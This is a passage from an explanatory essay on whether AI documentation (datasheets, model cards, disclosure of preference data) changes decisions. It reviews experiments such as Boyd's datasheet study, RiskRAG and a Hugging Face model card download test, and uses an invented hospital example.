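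Orr and Hugging Face disagree less than they seem to. Neither thinks a list of sources is enough, and Orr does not argue for publishing less. Explaining every choice could be an enormous task for web pages, because a program may have collected billions of them. It is much easier for preference data, because the developer has already written down much of what it wanted in the annotators' instructions. It could publish each version of those instructions with a sentence on why it changed.

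Someone would still have to check what companies disclose. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes an "enforcement gap" between what companies must disclose and the means of ensuring its accuracy, and traces the same problem in US nutrition labelling. It also describes an "outcome gap", where companies comply with a disclosure rule without changing the conduct that caused concern. Preference data is easier to check in one respect, because an auditor can compare the instructions with the labels. If the company published only its original instruction to reward caution, an auditor who read the last 8,000 pairs would find contractors repeatedly choosing the less cautious answer.

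## Whether the documents change what people do

The invented company could publish everything the hospital might want to know, including the reward model's 61% score on health questions, the change of instructions and the missing overdose filter. This would make patients safer only if someone at the hospital read it and did something differently.

The usual argument for documentation has five premises:

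1. The makers of a dataset or model know the relevant facts about it.
2. They state those facts truthfully.
3. People who might use the release read the document.
4. Reading it changes their decisions.
5. The changed decisions reduce harm.

There is good reason to doubt the first two, since developers often can't find out what shaped an upstream model, and many published cards omit risks and limitations. The last three depend on readers. Gebru and colleagues also claim that writing a datasheet leads its author to make better choices, an effect that would not depend on anyone reading it.

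Researchers have proposed documents more often than they have tested them. Winecoff and Bogen's *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) reviews 37 proposed frameworks and 22 empirical studies. Many tests are small. For example, *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) pilots a new card format with 23 practitioners.

### Engineers with and without a datasheet

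*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) reports the most direct experiment on datasheets. Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers and students an imaginary job for a chain of jewellery shops, which wanted software to detect faces and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Each participant received a description of the problem and 171 photographs, which Boyd had skewed so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people.

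Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. It acknowledged the skew and stated that the people in the photographs had not necessarily agreed to this use. Everyone thought aloud for about 25 minutes while planning what to do. Boyd then interviewed them and asked directly about ethical or legal issues only at the end.

| When the participant first mentioned an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without |
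|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The result favours datasheets, but the groups were tiny. If the datasheet had no effect, random assignment would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time.

How participants used the datasheet is more persuasive than the totals. Ten of the 11 who had it read at least some of it. Three complained about its length and closed it, then came back when they had questions about the data. One engineer dismissed several answers as irrelevant to the job, then read that nobody had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." Four participants, all of whom had the datasheet, suggested finding a different dataset, which is the closest the experiment came to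 measuring a changed decision.

An engineer who is being watched by a researcher and has only three things to look at is more likely to read a datasheet than an engineer working to a deadline. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were thinking about racial bias in policing.

Everyone in the control group named an ethical issue by the end of the interview, so a manager might get much of the benefit of a datasheet just by asking about ethics. Boyd thinks such questions could help, but suspects that if they became routine, people would eventually answer "no" out of habit.

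Asking engineers about problems in a dataset works only if they already know enough to answer. Participants in Boyd's experiment could see the photographs, and bias in face recognition was well known by 2020. But without a datasheet, nobody at the hospital could know that the invented company changed its instructions after 12,000 pairs, however often a manager asked. Datasheets may therefore matter more for preference data than for photographs, although Boyd's experiment can't show this.

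### Choosing a model

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) later recruited 38 AI developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two models, read about the risks, and choose again. They did this for two tasks, describing photographs for a media organisation's website and writing subtitles. Before choosing again, they read a short account of a real failure, such as a system that labelled a Black couple "gorillas", together with risk information about both models. This information came from the models' own cards for one task and from the paper's AI tool, also called RiskRAG, for the other. The tool compiles risks and remedies from similar models' cards and from reports of past accidents.

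After reading the ordinary cards, 76% of developers and 62% of designers switched models. After reading the RiskRAG reports, 82% and 70% did. It is unclear how much reading the documents changed these decisions, because nobody read the account of the accident without any risk information, and the accident alone could have caused much of the switching. Rao and colleagues had also chosen evenly matched models, with no right answer, so participants who reconsidered and switched had not necessarily chosen better.

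The participants' explanations are better evidence of a benefit. Three of the researchers scored them and found that developers and designers identified significantly more risks with the RiskRAG reports. Media professionals improved too, but not by a statistically significant amount. Developers and media professionals also became less confident in their choices after reading about the risks, which was probably the right reaction because the two models were evenly matched.

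The same project includes the closest thing to a controlled test of documentation for aligned models. Fifty developers saw the risk sections from the cards of two chat models, Phi-3-mini and StableBeluga2, and the corresponding RiskRAG reports. Each had to write an email asking a manager to approve one of the models for screening job applicants. They preferred the RiskRAG reports by 74% to 26%, and rated them higher for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 out of 5, against 3.40) and for explaining how to reduce them (4.08 against 3.08). But the task required them to argue for using the model, so the study can't show whether a good card would have led anyone to reject it.

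Length and layout probably matter too. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), 235 people wrote emails about a proposed use of AI with the help of either a short card or a long report. On average, those with the card finished sooner and wrote better emails. Some reasonably objected that the card was too simple for complex decisions, but the result still suggests that a 319-page system card would be more useful if it were shorter.

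In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) built a card that let readers test a model that classifies text as positive or negative. Readers could type in their own sentences or upload their own data. Of 20 analysts without formal training in machine learning, 18 found the interactive card easier to understand than the ordinary one, and 15 said they would use it at work. All of them saw the ordinary card first and then watched a demonstration of the interactive one, which may have made their responses more favorable. The idea still seems promising for a hospital, because a nurse could type in a patient's real question.

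### Forty-two new model cards

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, tested whether model cards affect downloads. They selected 42 fairly popular models on Hugging Face that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each. The cards took about 40 minutes each to write and averaged almost 600 words.

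The researchers then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after they uploaded the cards. They did the same for 92 similar models that received no new card, and subtracted that group's change from the change for the models with new cards. This removes the effect of anything that changed downloads across the whole site.

| Uploaded in the week of | New cards | Change with a new card | Change without one |
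|---|---|---|---|
| November 7, 2022 | 26 | +2.2% | +2.4% |
| November 14, 2022 | 16 | +29.0% | No significant change |

The first batch shows no benefit, and the second shows a large but uncertain one, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.6% to 47.5%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is hard to accept because Thanksgiving fell on November 24, within three weeks of both uploads, and the models without new cards were measured over the same holiday. With only 16 models in the second batch, a few that happened to become popular could account for much of the increase. Liang and colleagues call for larger randomised studies.

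Downloads are also an odd measure of success, because a good card should discourage some people from using the model. If the hospital looks elsewhere after reading that the company rules out medical advice, the card has worked, even though it led to one fewer download.

People may also open a card mainly to get the model running. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 cards for popular models on Hugging Face. Seventeen contained example code, but only 12 had explicit information about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. A developer could copy the code without seeing the warnings, and the download would still be counted.

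### Evidence from preference data

None of these experiments tested a datasheet for preference data. The only direct evidence comes from what happened after particular releases, and it is mixed.

Zephyr's developers trained on TruthfulQA's questions even though the UltraFeedback paper contained a warning about the benchmark, and participants at the DEF CON event never saw the document that ruled out legal advice for OLMo. In both cases the relevant guidance existed, but not where people were working.

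Olmo 3's records were more useful, since outside researchers used them to trace the model's sycophancy. But those researchers were specialists looking for a cause, and someone choosing a dataset with little time has less reason to study the records closely.

Three episodes can't establish how often documentation helps, but an experiment would be fairly easy to design. Georgiev, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked participants to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Participants could use ten AI systems for help and received different amounts of information about each system's quality. Researchers could similarly ask developers to choose among several preference datasets, give a random half of them full datasheets, and then test the models they trained. This would measure whether the datasheets changed developers' choices and whether they improved them.

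### A child-safety classifier

The strongest recent case that a model card can reduce harm concerns a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. OpenAI published the card in November 2026. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed it as a rare disclosure in a secretive field. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, was the first author of the original model card proposal, so she was likely to view the card favorably.

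The card reports results by estimated age, race and sex, much as that proposal recommended. The classifier's main signal detected about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

A platform could respond to this by changing the score at which it sends an image to a human reviewer, and the organisations that supply training data could check it for gaps. Researchers and funders would know which problem to work on, and OpenAI now has a published figure to improve on.

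But a platform can't use the card to decide whether a competitor's classifier would be better, because no competitor has published a card. The card could make OpenAI's product look worse than a product with a larger, undisclosed gap. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that companies fear criticism or liability, and reply that hiding a risk doesn't remove it. They are right, but the first company to publish still faces most of the criticism and liability.

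It is too early to know whether the card has protected any children. The evidence that publicity reduces harm comes mainly from other cases. Rodriguez and colleagues cite research on other kinds of image recognition, where greater transparency reduced racial bias. Crisan and colleagues cite evidence that public audits reduced bias at the audited companies, compared with other companies.

Audits can work even if few customers read them, because embarrassment may be enough to make a company fix its product. Model cards could work the same way. If so, the five premises leave out an important route from documentation to safety, in which a journalist or researcher reads the card and the developer changes the model. For this to happen, the card must contain something specific enough to be embarrassing, such as a figure of 61.3%.

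### Whether writing a datasheet changes its author

Boyd tested the effect of reading a datasheet. There is much less evidence that writing one improves the author's choices, and the best-known study of writers has discouraging results.

Heger and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they based the study on the datasheet questions and wanted to learn how practitioners approach documentation and what they find difficult. The participants did not connect the questions with responsible AI. They also struggled to work out what someone unfamiliar with their data would need to know, and wanted as much automation as possible.

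This is evidence against the idea that the questions prompt reflection by themselves. It is weaker evidence about Gebru and colleagues' recommendation to read the questions before collecting any data. The ACL checklist also had no clear immediate effect, but it usually comes at the end of a project.

*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study in which 45 practitioners from 28 organisations named documentation as one of the biggest challenges in putting machine learning into products. According to that study, the documentation of public datasets is "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data".

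Time is part of the problem. Liang and colleagues needed 40 minutes for each card, but an outsider can write only what is easy to find. The invented company might need more than 40 minutes just to find out who changed the instructions and why.

Unclear responsibility for writing the card also contributes. Hugging Face notes in its user study that if product managers write it, the people who built the model are detached from the result, and if engineers write it, they may stress only certain kinds of information. An engineer could, without meaning to hide anything, describe the training settings in detail and never mention the contractors.

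Some omissions are deliberate, or at least prudent. One of Boyd's participants said, "It's important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job." Boyd suggests making ethical problems part of engineers' job descriptions and rewarding people who report them. Chang and Custis surveyed 24 practitioners, according to *One Documentation Does Not Fit All* (2025). Rao and colleagues report that the pair would make documentation a required part of every AI project. That would give it priority, but an engineer who fears for their job could still satisfy the requirement with a vague paragraph.

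### Cards written by AI

AI models can now write a passable model card quickly. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, the tool MCGenie wrote cards for 48 models from their papers and other files. Twenty-six of the cards (54%) were entirely correct, and the others typically had one inaccurate section. The errors were mostly speculation or claims that the cited source didn't support.

The test favoured the tool because the researchers had picked popular models with long, detailed cards. The tool relied heavily on a model's research paper, and many models on Hugging Face don't have one. Its text also differed most from the original in sections that needed judgement, such as caveats and recommendations, which the hospital would most want to be right.

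In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 2,541 models and datasets and found a trade-off between filling in more of a card and staying faithful to the sources. When three AI models drafted the section on ethical considerations, they produced very similar text, mainly because the sources contained little on the subject. Agreement between AI models is therefore a poor reason to trust such a section.

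For the invented company, an AI model could summarise the method and count the pairs, but it couldn't report the change of instructions if nobody had written it down. It might instead write a fluent paragraph about contractors choosing "the more helpful response".

Automation is better suited to facts that software already records. Liang and colleagues found that only 639 of 32,111 cards discussed environmental impact, and that model-building tools had apparently generated 542 of those discussions. Without the tools, almost nobody would have reported a model's emissions. Liang and colleagues believe that automatic reporting raises developers' awareness, and it may, but a developer can publish an automatic figure without looking at it.

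Gebru and colleagues' objection to automation is therefore convincing for questions about reasons but much less so for counts. Labelling software would report how many pairs each contractor judged and how many ties the company discarded more reliably than a tired manager. But it is better for software to prompt people for the reasons behind a choice than to generate those reasons itself. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* takes this approach with a tool that nudges data scientists to consider what belongs in a model card while they are still developing the model.

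The invented company could do the same for its annotators' instructions. Whenever a manager edited them, the software could prompt for a one-sentence explanation and save it with the date. The manager would still know the reason and could still change their mind, which is the kind of reflection Gebru and colleagues wanted.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Even an accurate, thoughtful document may be a waste of effort. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandatory disclosure rarely achieves its aims. People don't read most loan terms, privacy notices and consent forms, often don't understand the ones they do read, and seldom decide differently as a result. Adding more information makes each document harder to use, and every new document leaves people with less attention for the others.

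The experiments give some support to Chae and colleagues' reply that model cards are for technically capable readers. The engineers in Boyd's study mostly read the datasheet, and developers in Rao and colleagues' study explained their choices better with a fuller risk report. In *Impact Assessment Card*, developers and compliance experts wrote better emails with the card than ordinary people did, although these two groups probably write more such emails at work.

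But specialists miss things too, as Zephyr's developers did despite their technical skill. All ten experts in Crisan and colleagues' first study doubted that an analyst without specialist training would understand an ordinary model card or know what to do with it, and three noted that terms such as "precision" and "recall" can trouble even students of the subject. Expertise is also narrow. The hospital's engineer may understand a reward model but not realise how dangerous it is to miss an overdose, while the doctor may know the danger but not understand the model.

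Disclosures can change what ordinary people choose. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), participants chose between a large AI model and a smaller one. Only 4.7% of those without information about energy use chose the smaller model, compared with 39.3% of those who saw it. They saw a simple comparison at the moment of choosing, which is very different from a long document on another page. Safety is harder to reduce to one figure, since a model can be good at refusing dangerous requests and bad at recognising an emergency.

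Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should begin with a particular reader and the decision that reader has to make. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that drafts disclosure guidance, and Allison-Hope is a consultant to it. They borrow a test from financial reporting, where information is "material" if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the main readers' decisions. Applied to the invented release, the test might give:

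| Reader | Decision | Facts that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital engineer | Whether to build on the chat model | The downloadable version has no overdose filter |
| Hospital doctor | Which answers a person must check | The model's most common error is to miss that a caller needs urgent care |
| Another AI developer | Whether to train on the pairs | The instructions changed after 12,000 pairs |

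This test helps a company decide what to put first, but it is a poor way to decide what to leave out. A company that applied it strictly could omit the contractors' pay, which would probably change none of these decisions. The contractors have the most reason to care about their pay, but they aren't the document's main readers and have little influence over what the company publishes.

One document also can't serve every reader equally well. In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024) rewrite a technical description in plain language. They accept that their version would be too thin for AI researchers, but it gives policymakers enough to ask sensible follow-up questions, which is a realistic aim for a summary.

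Many people will learn about a model from someone who has read its card. Campsie and colleagues tried to fit the most useful facts about new models onto something the size of a Pokémon card, and note that Mowshowitz writes reviews of system cards that are often as long as books. This weakens Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection, because a long document can be worth publishing if a few experts read it closely and tell others what matters.

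A dataset of 20,000 preference pairs usually won't get the attention that famous chat models do, so the invented company can't count on anyone to find the important sentence on page 30 of its datasheet and tell the hospital about it. It should put the change of instructions at the top of the dataset's download page, where developers will see it even if they read nothing else.
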